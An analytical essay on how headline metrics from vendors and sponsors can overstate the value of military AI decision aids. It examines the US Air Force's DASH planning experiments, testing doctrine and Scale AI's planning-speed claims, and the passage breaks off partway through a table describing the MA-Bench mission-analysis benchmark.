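# When vendor-chosen metrics overstate the value of military AI decision aids

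## How military decision aids are measured, and who chooses the metric

A military decision aid is software that sorts information, identifies targets or proposes plans for a human who then decides. Warships and missile batteries have carried such software for decades, and machine learning has since widened its use in headquarters. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) expect combat systems to include narrow AI tools such as image classifiers that spot targets, route planners for uncrewed vehicles, predictors of mechanical failure and recommender systems for commanders. The main such product in the US military is the Maven Smart System, AI-assisted targeting and command software that Palantir largely built.

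Suppliers and military offices often advertise these tools with a headline comparison, a single publicised figure that compares the tool with human staff or an older method. They say, for example, that the tool works "90 percent faster", or that 20 people with it do the work of 2,000. The people, method or period the tool is compared with is the comparator, and the choice of comparator matters a good deal. Even an accurate figure can be of little use to a commander judging whether a force with the tool will win more of its fights. Its usefulness depends on who counted what, and under what conditions.

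### From finding a target to choosing a plan

US forces commonly divide an attack into six steps. They find a possible target, fix its position, track it, match it with a weapon and obtain approval, engage it, and assess the damage. Software can help at any step. It can flag a vehicle in hours of drone video, merge a radar track with an intercepted radio call, suggest which aircraft could arrive first, or compare photographs from before and after a strike. A person still has to accept, change or reject the output. The software most easily raises throughput, the number of targets, plans or decisions that a staff processes in a given time.

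Other decision aids work on courses of action (COAs), the candidate plans from which a commander chooses how to solve a military problem. In ALSSA's *Operation Assessment* (2026), a manual shared by the US services, the staff develops several COAs, wargames them and compares them on attributes the commander has supplied. The commander then approves one. Software that writes COAs in seconds shortens development, but the staff still has to wargame them, and that work grows with the number of COAs. A common measure of plan quality is the validity rate, the share of a tool's or a staff's plans that judges consider workable. A workable plan can still be poor, and different judges may produce a different rate.

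### Performance and effectiveness

Doctrine for running operations distinguishes two kinds of measure. A measure of performance (MOP), in the wording that ALSSA takes from joint doctrine, is "an indicator to gauge how well an action is executed". A measure of effectiveness (MOE) tracks change in the state of a system by comparing observations over time. "System" here means the situation that the force wants to change, such as a border, a city or an enemy air force, not equipment. In the manual, MOPs are used to judge whether the force is doing things right, and MOEs to judge whether it is doing the right things.

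In one of the manual's examples, the number of friendly sorties against approved targets near a city is an MOP, and the number of enemy patrols near that city is an MOE. An air force can fly every sortie on schedule even as enemy patrols increase. In another example, the gallons of diesel that a unit gives to local security forces each month are an MOP, and the number of tips to a telephone hotline is an MOE.

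ALSSA gives three ways this can happen: the force performed the wrong task, performed the right one badly, or met an adversary who countered it. A decision aid can fail in the same ways. It can quickly nominate targets that do not matter to the campaign, or write plans whose timings fail once aircraft need fuel, or the enemy can learn what its classifier looks for and hide it. None of these failures would change a figure for plans per hour. ALSSA also says that MOPs are typically simple to choose and MOEs typically hard, which partly explains why press releases report MOPs.

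People who buy and test equipment use these terms differently from joint doctrine. AcqNotes, a reference site on defence acquisition, quotes a definition of a measure of effectiveness (MOE) as "a measure of the ability of a system to meet its specified needs", where the system is the equipment. Several measures of performance (MOPs), along with measures of how well the equipment holds up in service, may feed a single MOE. Joint doctrine has no such hierarchy. A programme office could therefore report the share of required targets that its software finds as a measure of effectiveness, while an operations staff would call the same number a measure of performance. Both vocabularies still distinguish how well a system or staff does its task (performance) from whether the mission achieved its purpose under realistic conditions (effectiveness), and headline comparisons nearly always measure performance.

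US test policy also uses a term more closely tied to the mission. The DoD instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) defines operational effectiveness as the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its required missions in environments that include an enemy's interference. Because this definition judges the unit, a planning tool is ineffective to the extent that a tired brigade staff cannot use it, however good its plans are. Operational suitability is the degree to which a force can field the system and keep it in the field, and it includes reliability, availability, compatibility with other equipment, manpower, training and the human interface. A tool that writes excellent plans but needs the maker's engineers on hand to restart it has a suitability problem.

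For classifiers, DoD's (2024) companion manual on AI-enabled systems defines accuracy as the percentage of classifications that are correct, precision as the share of positive identifications that are correct, and recall as the share of actual positives that the model finds. The choice of measure matters a great deal when targets are rare. If 5 of every 100 vehicles on a road are missile launchers, software that labels every vehicle harmless is 95 percent accurate but has a recall of zero.

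### Demonstrations, experiments, exercises and operational tests

The meaning of a number depends on the event that produced it. A developer's demonstration shows what a product can do. The developer usually supplies the data, the scenario and the operators, and ends the event once it has made its point. Developmental testing is more formal. Contractors and the government run it to get feedback on a design before production, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. Browne and Bailey warn against reading much into a single success of this kind. An AI model can reach level 7 on the Pentagon's nine-point scale of technological readiness, which requires a prototype in an operational environment, and then fail on inputs unlike its training data.

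The military runs experiments to learn whether an idea deserves more money. An experiment may compare software with human planners on the same problem, as the US Air Force's DASH experiments did. The organiser is often the sponsor, the military office that funds or promotes a tool and often publishes its results. The organiser writes the scenario, chooses what the tool is compared with and appoints the judges. Tight control reduces the number of other factors that could affect the comparison, but it also makes the setting less like war.

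Exercises make the opposite trade-off. A headquarters runs an exercise to train its people, so the workload and confusion can be fairly realistic, but it is unlikely to pause the exercise to collect clean data or repeat it without the software. DoD tells testers to use exercises as much as they can, but requires a dedicated test for any question the exercise leaves open.

An operational test puts a production-standard system in the hands of typical users under realistic conditions, and an organisation independent of the developer runs it. Each US military department has an agency that runs these tests and reports directly to the service chief. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these agencies' tests and reports to Congress. For major weapon programmes, *Title 10* of the U.S. Code forbids operational testing until the Director has approved the plan in writing.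 Afterwards, the Director must report whether the test was adequate and whether its results confirm that the equipment is "effective and suitable for combat". An assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation does not count as an operational test.

Two of the statute's rules affect who picks the metric. The contractor's employees may take part in the test only to the extent that they would do the same work in combat. A company that helped develop or produce the system cannot help set the criteria for data collection, performance assessment or evaluation. Neither rule applies to demonstrations, experiments or exercises, so the vendor's engineers may sit beside the operators in those settings, and the vendor may help decide what to measure.

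Formal testing still has gaps for this class of software. DoD recognises five types of operational test event, from early assessments that may rest largely on documents to full initial tests and follow-on tests after fielding. Which of these a tool undergoes depends on how the Pentagon buys it. Programmes on the software pathway must pass an initial operational test, but an urgent purchase or a rapid prototype can reach users after a lighter event, sometimes an "operational demonstration", which is an official test despite its name. The scale of testing also varies. In its manual on test strategies, DoD (2024) tells programmes to base the amount of independent testing on factors such as the system's complexity, the realism of the test environment and the damage a failure would do.

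The manual on AI-enabled systems requires testers to hold back independent test data that the developer never sees and to evaluate the human and the machine as a team, including whether users notice when the software misbehaves. Sales demonstrations seldom do either. But DoD excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning from the manual until test procedures for them mature, so a language model that drafts COAs falls under only the general rules. Those rules are also changing. In November 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered the department to reduce test oversight, months after a memorandum cutting DOT&E's civilian staff. By March 2026, GAO had recorded a plan to revise weapon-system test policy by the end of the year.

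### What a vendor, a sponsor and a tester each want from a number

A vendor, a sponsor and an independent tester can watch the same software at the same time and publish different figures without anyone lying. The vendor has a product to sell and knows best what it does well. It can choose a flattering comparator, and it has no general duty to publish the runs that went badly. Its internal measures may be excellent engineering tools, but it selects which results to use in its marketing. The National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998), written by an expert panel on defence testing, conjectured that contractors would be more willing to leave problems unresolved if there were no formal decision on whether to go ahead with production.

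A sponsor's figures are easier to mistake for independent ones because they come from people in uniform, but the panel's account of programme managers suggests caution. The panel described managers who earn promotion by getting a programme to its next milestone, tend to see defects as things to fix later, and have reason to keep bad news from legislators who might delay or cancel the work. It added that this description was slightly exaggerated and that the managers were conscientious. A manager may know that a fault is easy to repair but fear, with good reason, that Congress will not believe it. By the early 1980s Congress had recognised the incentive to withhold bad news, and this was a primary motive for creating DOT&E in 1983. GAO still finds weapon programmes that start from optimistic assumptions about how they will perform in testing.

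Independent testers do not need the programme to succeed, and they may be blamed if a fault they missed surfaces in combat, so they are likely to err on the side of caution. Developers complain of the resulting delay and expense and of "overzealous testers", according to a 1997 GAO review that the National Research Council quotes. Testing can also be less independent in practice than it is meant to be. The Council's panel described the scoring conference, where six to eight people, including representatives of the programme manager, decide whether an apparent test failure will count as one. In 1987 GAO found that many DOT&E reports repeated the services' own documents word for word, though the office had largely corrected this by the time the panel wrote. One remedy is to give testers access to raw data. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* gives the Director access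 to all the department's records that the office considers necessary, and DoD requires contracts to give government testers the contractor's test data and reports.

### How much of a better tool reaches the mission

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a mission succeeds only if four things go right. The input data must be correct, the software's recommendation must be sound, the humans must use it properly, and the force must carry out the decision. Let the probabilities be 0.90, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.90, and treat the four as independent for the moment. The chance of success is their product:

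0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.58

Now the vendor improves the software, raising the share of sound recommendations from 80 to 97 percent. The vendor can truthfully advertise 85 percent fewer bad recommendations, but mission success rises by only 12 points, to about 71 percent, because the software's success rate is multiplied by the other factors, whose product is only 0.73. Even flawless software would raise mission success only to 73 percent. Leaving the software unchanged and raising each of the other factors from 0.90 to 0.95 would bring mission success to 69 percent, a gain of ten points from better data, training and execution.

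The factors need not be independent, and if they aren't, the simple product can be far from the true success rate. With the same four starting rates, success could lie anywhere between 50 percent, if no two failures fell on the same mission, and 80 percent, if the failures overlapped as much as possible. A harder problem is that improving the tool may change how people use it. Browne and Bailey note that users of military automation both under-trust and over-trust it. Suppose officers cannot follow the better version's reasoning and act properly on its sound advice only 75 percent of the time. Success is then 59 percent, and nearly all of the gain is lost.

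Over-trust does damage because people stop correcting bad recommendations, and the multiplication leaves such corrections out. If the staff used to correct half of the old version's errors, its 0.80 was in effect 0.90, and the mission was already succeeding about 66 percent of the time. If the same staff stop checking the new version because it is nearly always right, the mission succeeds 71 percent of the time, and the gain shrinks to five points. The tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking is called automation bias, and a test of the software alone cannot detect it.

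### The case for measuring performance

Measures of performance are still useful because they are cheap, repeatable and available before a war. For *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) recruited 25 people, mostly cadets, and paid them $50 each for about two and a half hours. Each participant commanded a simulated mission in which three drones searched for missile threats to a convoy and an air team struck what they found. The decision aid followed the commander's gaze and flashed a warning if an important change went unnoticed for three seconds. Commanders scored significantly better, on a scale from 0 to 10, with the aid than without it. Such a clean comparison would not be possible in a war, because no commander gets an equivalent convoy twice, once with the aid and once without.

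Performance measures also need smaller samples. In the invented mission, distinguishing a 58 percent success rate from a 71 percent one takes about 230 missions with each version of the software, at the conventional 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. Distinguishing a version whose recommendations are sound 80 percent of the time from one whose recommendations are sound 97 percent of the time takes about 50 recommendations from each. A developer who waited for mission-level proof would seldom learn anything in time to use it. Mission outcomes also have many causes, and a bad outcome may be due more to the weather or the enemy than to the software.

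In some missions, speed largely decides the outcome. A crew defending against a ballistic missile has minutes at most, and a correct decision made after impact is useless. Time to decide is a measure of performance, but here it comes close to being a measure of effectiveness. How close it comes in a given mission depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose an hour passes between the sighting of a mobile launcher and the impact of a weapon, and planning takes ten minutes of it. Cutting planning time by 90 percent reduces the hour to 51 minutes, which is enough to catch a launcher that leaves after 55 minutes but not one that leaves after 40.

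## The US Air Force's DASH experiments: AI tools against human planners, 2025–2026

In Las Vegas in September 2025, the US Air Force gave military crews and AI tools a set of battle problems to plan for. This was the third event in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Most of the human planners in the series were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force reported that the tools wrote courses of action (COAs) up to 90 percent faster than traditional methods, and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were valid, against 48 percent of the humans' plans.

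The figures came from the Air Force, which sponsored the experiments. Its Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) Cross-Functional Team, which works on connecting commanders with sensors and weapons, led the events, and an Air Force public affairs office announced the results. The Air Force asked that the companies at DASH-2 remain anonymous, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and it did not identify those at DASH-3 either. One vendor, the Virginia software company Raft, announced that its StarSage system had achieved a 99 percent success rate in identifying and responding to hostile formations, in under two seconds, at what was apparently the first DASH event. Raft did not explain what counted as a success, and the Air Force's account of DASH-1 contains no such figure.

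The ABMS team has less reason than a vendor to overstate the value of any one product, but it has a stake in the general approach because it designed the scheme that the experiments test.

### Thirteen decisions, one at a time

The scheme is the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which Col. Jonathan Zall of the ABMS team developed in 2022. It divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which make up battle management (DefenseScoop, *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*). Each decision informs the next. A crew works out what it could do about an object, then which weapon would do it best, then what else the attack needs. Zall told DefenseScoop, "We're not professional scientists", but said the team was trying to use the scientific method.

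Each DASH event focused on one of these decisions. Companies spent up to two weeks writing software for it alongside battle managers, and the organisers compared the results with those of crews who worked without the software.

An earlier event in September 2024 followed the same plan over five days. In its *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024), the Air Force Research Laboratory promised a comparison with a baseline and "rigorous defensible analysis". It said it would share the results with participants and government stakeholders, but did not mention the public. Eight companies and a military team took part. Members of the ABMS team assessed the tools themselves, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* (2024). Col. Christopher Cannon, who then led the team, said the results exceeded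 human ability but the team did not yet have good enough data for "any final assertions". The Air Force also called its figures from all three 2025 events "initial".

### DASH-1: sevenfold speed

DASH-1, in April 2025, dealt with the first of the three decisions, which the Air Force calls "perceive actionable entity". The crew has to decide which actions towards something in the battlespace are possible, permissible and desirable, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Four companies and an Air Force coding team built the tools.

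Henley (2025) reports in an Air Force release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, that US and Canadian battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then faced "similar but not identical" scenarios with the new software. The human-machine team's average decision time fell sevenfold. The software alone responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with a similar error rate.

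Every crew ran the baseline first, so the crews had practised by the second scenario, and the release does not rule out that the second scenario was easier. Practice probably cannot explain all of the sevenfold change, but it could explain some of it. The release also mixes two comparisons. The sevenfold figure describes people using software, which resembles how a headquarters would fight, but the figures for problems answered and valid solutions describe software running without people, which does not.

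### DASH-2: ten plans in eight seconds

In July 2025, DASH-2 moved on to "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon system for a target. Six companies and an Air Force team competed, testing their code in 45-minute simulations of an air attack. They often sat next to the battle managers and changed the software as they got feedback.

Accounts of the event give different figures for how much faster the tools were. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a member of the ABMS team, said that human staff took about 16 minutes to generate three COAs, while the tools generated ten in "roughly eight seconds". The outlet compared the number of COAs produced per unit of time and got a 400-fold difference. Comparing the total times gives a 120-fold difference. Col. John Ohlund, who had succeeded Cannon as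 head of the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations "sixteen-fold faster", and one airman recalled a human baseline of about ten minutes, not 16. Ohlund did not explain what his figure covered. A sixteenth of 16 minutes is one minute, which might include the time a person took to read the list and choose from it, but that is a guess.

The counts of plans are also hard to reconcile. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the machines generated 30 times more options than the human teams, but ten machine plans to three human ones is only about three times as many. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. "Solution" here seems to mean a match between a weapon and a target, which is much less work than a full plan with routes, refuelling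 and timings.

Henley puts the software's accuracy on par with the humans', and adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised one tool's validity rate from 70 percent to more than 90. The higher figure is a projection, and about three in ten of the recommendations the tool actually made would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave an example of the kind of error he meant, in which the software picks a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. A battle manager can easily miss this mistake because the weapon is a sensible choice on most days. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and expected later tools to do better.

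A single fix would have corrected most of the bad recommendations, which suggests that the errors had a common cause. If a tool fails to account for cloud cover, all ten of its plans may have the same flaw. A commander with ten plans from one algorithm may therefore have far fewer than ten independent chances of a workable one.

### DASH-3: 97 percent against 48

DASH-3 set a harder task. Given a weapon already matched to a target, a tool had to add whatever else the attack needed, such as tanker aircraft, jamming, intelligence support and routes. Seven teams, six of them from companies, took part along with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The problems ranged from an ordinary airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

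Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, quotes Ohlund on the results. The tools generated courses of action in under a minute and were "up to 90% faster than traditional methods", and the best of them reached "97% viability and tactical validity". Humans typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable and valid. The speed figures do not quite fit together, since cutting 19 minutes by 90 percent leaves nearly two minutes, so the 90 percent figure, if anything, understates the speed of the fastest tools.

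The comparison is between the best tool and the typical human. Henley gives no validity rate for the average tool, the worst tool or the best human crew. She also does not report how many plans the judges scored, who the judges were or what made a plan valid. The Air Force Research Laboratory's invitation to companies, *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), lists decision speed, correctness, completeness and user experience as criteria but includes no scoring rubric. The laboratory promised bidders further details of the experiment.

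The percentages imply minimum sample sizes. If 97 percent is a plain share of plans, rounded to a whole number, the best tool must have had at least 29 plans scored, because no smaller sample gives a share that rounds to 97 percent (28 out of 29 does). The human figure requires at least 21 plans. Even with samples that small, a gap of 49 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the plans were independent. They may not have been, since one crew probably wrote several of them and many plans addressed the same problem.

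Ohlund gave the best explanation for the low human score. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, he said the organisers had pushed the operators "outside of their comfort zone" with problems that spanned several services, and gave them an hour. Most had trained to run Air Force operations in the air, and one enlisted airman with two years' training had no electronic warfare experience. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund said the group also included senior people and the organisers rotated operators through the seats. But even senior-level experience in air operations would not have prepared them for tasks such as protecting a drifting ship.

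The data were also unfamiliar to the crews, who normally work on classified networks with real performance figures for weapons and sensors. Getting new software approved for those networks can take months, so the organisers used unclassified approximations. Humans and tools received the same briefing package, about 20 pages with the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. People under time pressure forgot or misremembered parts of it, but Ohlund said the computer does not forget.

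The organisers deliberately added stress so that the operators would feel rushed, as they would in a war. This is a fair thing to test, and it counts in the tools' favour because stress does not affect software. The same is true, up to a point, of the unfamiliar problems. If the Air Force expects its battle managers to handle ships and satellites in the next war and has not trained them to, 48 percent may be a decent estimate of how today's crews would do. It is a poor estimate of how trained crews would do, and training is an alternative to buying the software.

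The caveat about data preparation applies to the 97 percent. The company with the best tool had "normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative parts of the briefing into a form its software could use. People did this work, and the "under one minute" does not appear to include their time. Breaking Defense reports no comparable preparation by the other companies. In a war the data would change hourly, so someone would have to keep preparing them.

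The event itself had two further limits. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output from a language model), but the organisers had given the tools a small, human-checked set of facts to work from, which is a well-known way to prevent them. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use. An American lieutenant who took part called some of the output "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from, so a plan can pass as valid and still need work.

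### MASH and the summer of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the tasks from the first three DASH events in sequence, in an experiment called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH. One company's tool passed its output to another's through software from the Air Force Research Laboratory. This is closer to real use, because an error in the first task can now spoil the second and third. Six companies and a military team built tools, and members of the Space Force joined the crews.

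The published results are less detailed than before. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) gives no validity rate. It quotes Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and that they completed five or six with the tool. By then, the team also had an extra week of practice. The operators served as "expert evaluators" while the developers sat directly behind them, a setup that helps improve software but is a poor way to evaluate it. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was still under way and that initial trends mirrored the earlier successes (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

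Another DASH event followed in July 2026, on a decision called "posture and sustain assets". Air Force Research Laboratory's *Call 02 DASH* (2026) offered at most $36,000 per award, to evaluate ideas rather than buy finished software. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speed or validity figures for the event, but describes a new system that showed vendors and operators their metrics after each trial, including the baseline runs. This feedback helps developers learn faster, but it also allows them to tune a tool to the metrics. If they do, the scores become a weaker guide to how the tool will perform on new problems.

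Across the series, the size of the reported gain depends on whether the Air Force's timing included a person. Crews using software were seven times faster at DASH-1 and, by one captain's estimate, five or six times more productive at MASH. The reported gains in software output at DASH-2 range from 16 to 400 times. The laboratory's questions for DASH-3 were how fast the human-machine team decides, how many errors it makes and how confident the operator is in its solution. Henley mentions final runs at DASH-2 that compared crews with and without the tools, so the Air Force presumably has some of the answers, but the numbers it chose to publicise from DASH-2 and DASH-3 are mostly about the software.

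### The time it takes to check a plan

Claude said that "for the foreseeable future" a human would have to make sure the plans were viable. The 400-fold figure does not include the time this takes.

Suppose a commander wants three valid plans, and 70 percent of plans are valid whether humans or the tool write them. That assumption combines the one published rate from DASH-2 with the Air Force's statement that errors were on par. Assume also that an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, an invented figure because the Air Force has not published one. The officer must check an average of 3 ÷ 0.70, or about 4.3 plans, to get three valid ones. Humans write a plan every 5.3 minutes, so writing and checking by hand takes 4.3 × (5.3 + 2), or about 31 minutes. With the tool, writing takes a few seconds and checking takes 8.6 minutes, which makes the whole job about 3.6 times faster.

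The result depends heavily on the checking time:

| Time to check one plan | Three valid plans by hand | With the tool | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 minutes | 3 seconds | 400 times |
| 30 seconds | 25 minutes | 2.2 minutes | 11 times |
| 2 minutes | 31 minutes | 8.6 minutes | 3.6 times |
| 5 minutes | 44 minutes | 21 minutes | 2.1 times |

If human planners check their work as they write and need no separate review, the gain at two minutes falls to 2.7 times. Subtle errors make checking take longer, because an officer has to know how cloud affects infrared seekers to catch the mistake Claude described.

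DASH-3's results favor the software more. If 19 minutes and one minute are the times for a single plan, and each check still takes two minutes, a human crew needs about 44 minutes (21 ÷ 0.48) per valid plan and the best tool needs about three (3 ÷ 0.97). The tool is then about 14 times faster, and about half the human time is spent on plans that fail. A higher validity rate saves a lot of time here, and once checking takes up most of the time, it saves more than generating plans faster would.

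The time needed for checking also limits the value of generating many solutions. At two minutes each, checking 6,000 solutions would take an officer 200 hours. The tools at DASH-2 ranked their recommendations, so a battle manager would look at only the top few. The tools' usefulness then depends on whether they rank the good options highest, which none of the published figures measures. In its request for DASH-3, the laboratory predicted more COAs than people could make sense of by manual analysis, and suggested showing them as a network diagram.

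### One step of thirteen

Generating COAs is one of the 13 decisions in battle management, and Ohlund described it to SIGNAL Media as "just one small portion of the larger apparatus".

The Air Force has not published a time for each step. If all 13 steps took equally long and followed one another, making one of them 90 percent faster would save 0.90 ÷ 13, or about 7 percent of the total. In a process that took an hour, the crew would gain about four minutes. Making the step instantaneous would save less than 8 percent.

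The steps probably do not take equal time, and assuming they do may understate how much time the tools save. Building a COA with tankers, jammers and routes may be among the slowest steps. If it took half of the total time, the same tool would save 45 percent. Covering several steps, as MASH did, is more promising. Making three steps 90 percent faster would save about 21 percent under the equal-time assumption, and the Air Force intends to cover more of the 13. Those savings add up only if the crew can act on each output as soon as it arrives. A tool that produces 300 options where there used to be three may slow the next step.

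### The best of six tools

The 97 percent figure comes from the highest-scoring tool. Picking a tool for its high score exaggerates its quality, because the top scorer tends to be lucky as well as good.

Imagine that six companies brought equally good tools, each of which produces valid plans 75 percent of the time, and that judges scored 30 plans from each. Both numbers are assumptions. The first sits a little above the 70 percent from DASH-2, and the second is close to the minimum that the rounding allows. A single tool's score would vary around 75 percent with a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 30), or 7.9 points. The highest of six such scores lies on average about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean:

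75 + 1.27 × 7.9 ≈ 85

So a sponsor who reported only the best tool's score would, on average, report about 85 percent, ten points above any tool's true score. With 100 plans per tool, the best score would average about 80 percent, which is one reason the missing sample size matters.

Luck of this kind is very unlikely to explain the whole result. Under the same assumptions, the chance that any of the six tools would get at least 29 of its 30 plans right is about 1 percent. If the tools had been no better than the humans, with a true rate of 48 percent, the best of six would score about 60 percent on average. The winning tool at DASH-3 was almost certainly better than the crews on those problems, and very probably better than an average of 75 percent. The data preparation Ohlund described is a plausible reason.

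The same arithmetic applies to people. If the Air Force had scored six equally good crews on 30 plans each and reported only the best crew's result, the human figure would have been about 60 percent instead of 48.

### What a fair rerun would change

The experiments give good evidence that software can turn a well-prepared briefing into many candidate plans within a minute, and that a small team can write such software in two weeks. They also show that crews working in a hurry with unfamiliar forces and data write many plans that would not work, and that the best tool did much better in the same conditions. These findings are useful to an office deciding what to develop next, but all the published figures are measures of performance, and none covers what happens when a plan is carried out.

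A fair rerun would put crews alone, software alone and crews with software on the same problems. Half the crews would use the software first and the other half second, so that practice could not favour the software. The crews would already have trained on problems involving several services and would work on their own networks with real data. That would make the event classified, which would probably keep some of the companies out, a real drawback for the Air Force. Companies would receive the raw briefing at the same time as the crews, or the organisers would count the hours spent preparing it. Nobody would change the code after the briefing was released.

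Judges from outside the ABMS team would score the plans without knowing who or what had written them. Each plan would be timed until an officer had checked and accepted it. To test directly for automation bias, organisers could plant a few errors like the infrared weapon under cloud and count how many the crews caught. They would publish the number of plans and the score of every tool. To detect a rise in validity from 48 percent for crews alone to 70 percent for crews with software, they would need about 75 plans from each group at the usual significance level and power, or more if each crew wrote several.

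The two DASH-3 scores would probably be closer in such a test. Training and familiar data should raise the crews' 48 percent, and raw data should lower the best tool's 97 percent. The speed advantage would more likely resemble the fivefold to sevenfold gain that crews using software achieved at DASH-1 and MASH than the 400-fold gain reported in headlines. The smaller gain would still be valuable to a crew with an hour to plan.

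## AI for written staff planning: the "36 percent faster" claim and what graded tests found

Unlike the battle managers in the DASH experiments, who started with a well-defined problem, a headquarters staff planning a campaign has to work out what the problem is from a stack of documents before anyone can propose a solution. US forces call this step mission analysis. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on this task, describes it as the first step in which the staff produces its own judgements. The staff reads the order from above, the intelligence reports, the list of available forces and the commander's initial guidance. It then lists the tasks that the order states or implies, what the force must and must not do, the facts it can rely on and the assumptions it needs to keep planning. It also sets out the risks and the information the commander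 still lacks, and restates the mission in one sentence.

Every later planning step depends on mission analysis. If a staff officer records an unconfirmed report as fact, each course of action may be based on that mistake. Most of the output is text, so mission analysis is an obvious job for a language model. It is also hard to score, because two sound briefs can differ in wording, organisation and emphasis.

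### Thunderforge

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, chose the San Francisco company Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a prototype project to speed up large-scale military planning. The defence company Anduril and Microsoft are partners, and the first users are the US headquarters for the Indo-Pacific and for Europe. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*, staff officers there spend hundreds of hours gathering data from incompatible computer systems before they can analyse any of it. DIU and Scale AI told the outlet that Thunderforge would automate many staff processes, help draft plans and run AI wargames of alternative courses of action.

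Scale AI's January 2026 white paper, *The Agentic Revolution in War*, emphasizes the wargames most. A theatre-wide plan can take up to two years, and specialists must run the simulation software that tests it, so staffs often skip the simulation in a crisis. Thunderforge would let an ordinary planner request a simulation in plain language, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) would run it and report the results. The company wrote that Thunderforge was "not focused on" finishing planning paperwork faster, because language models could already do that easily. Testing was under way at both headquarters.

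By July, Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), written for European readers, described such systems as "already working in U.S. combatant commands". It left "operational evidence" to later papers in the series.

### Where the 36 percent comes from

The best-known figure for this kind of software, from autumn 2026, is that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster, with output as good as or better than that of control groups. *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America news item dated 6 October, attributes the figure to Breaking Defense and credits the result to "independent testing by a leading defense research organization". The item also describes a new Scale AI eBook for senior military staff.

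A sign-up page for a Scale AI eBook, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, makes a larger claim, offering to "compress strategic and operational planning time by 36%". Mission analysis is one of seven steps in the US joint planning process. If all seven took equally long, making this one 36 percent shorter would save about 5 percent of planning time. If mission analysis took a third of the total, the saving would be 12 percent. Planning as a whole would be 36 percent shorter only if the other six steps shrank by as much on average, and the news item mentions no test of those.

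Neither the news item nor the sign-up page names the research organisation or gives the number of teams, their members' experience, the documents they used or the length of the test. Neither page states who judged quality, on what scale, or whether the judges knew which teams had used AI. The sign-up page advertises results from Thunderforge, but neither page makes clear that Thunderforge was the software tested. The "independent" organisation may have had no stake in the outcome, or it may have been a contractor that Scale AI hired. Either could run an honest test, but a reader would want to know which one this was.

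The "36 percent faster" figure is slightly ambiguous. If teams took 36 percent less time, as the sign-up page implies, a 100-hour job takes 64 hours. If they worked at 1.36 times the normal speed, it takes about 74 hours.

The missing sample size matters most for the claim about quality, because a small test can find "equal" quality just by failing to detect a difference. Suppose five teams used the software and five did not, and their scores had a standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point scale. If the software lowered scores by 15 points, the test would miss the drop about 70 percent of the time at the usual significance level.

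The claim still has a good deal in its favour. As described, the test compared people using the software, as a headquarters would, with people working without it, whereas the Air Force's best-known DASH figures compared software alone with people alone. The test also measured quality. And a 36 percent gain in speed is modest, about what one would expect if people still had to read and correct what the software wrote. A commander could reasonably treat the result as promising and ask Scale AI for the report.

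### MA-Bench: ten crises and 1,257 requirements

Scale AI has published a much more detailed test of its own, MA-Bench, produced by a team made up mostly of its employees. The scenarios, scoring rules and every graded brief are public, so outsiders can check the results. MA-Bench tested twenty language models, working alone, on mission analysis for ten invented crises set in real places. For each crisis, the model received ten to twelve documents styled like a real planning packet, some incomplete or contradictory, and had to write a brief of at most 3,000 words.

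Experts had prepared a list of yes-or-no requirements for each crisis, 1,257 in all. About a third can be met with something that one document states outright, another third by combining several facts, and slightly more than a third only by making a judgement that appears in no document. Each requirement is weighted by importance, with negative weights for mistakes such as treating an assessment made with moderate confidence as confirmed fact.

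| Kind of requirement | Weight | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +9 | 484 |
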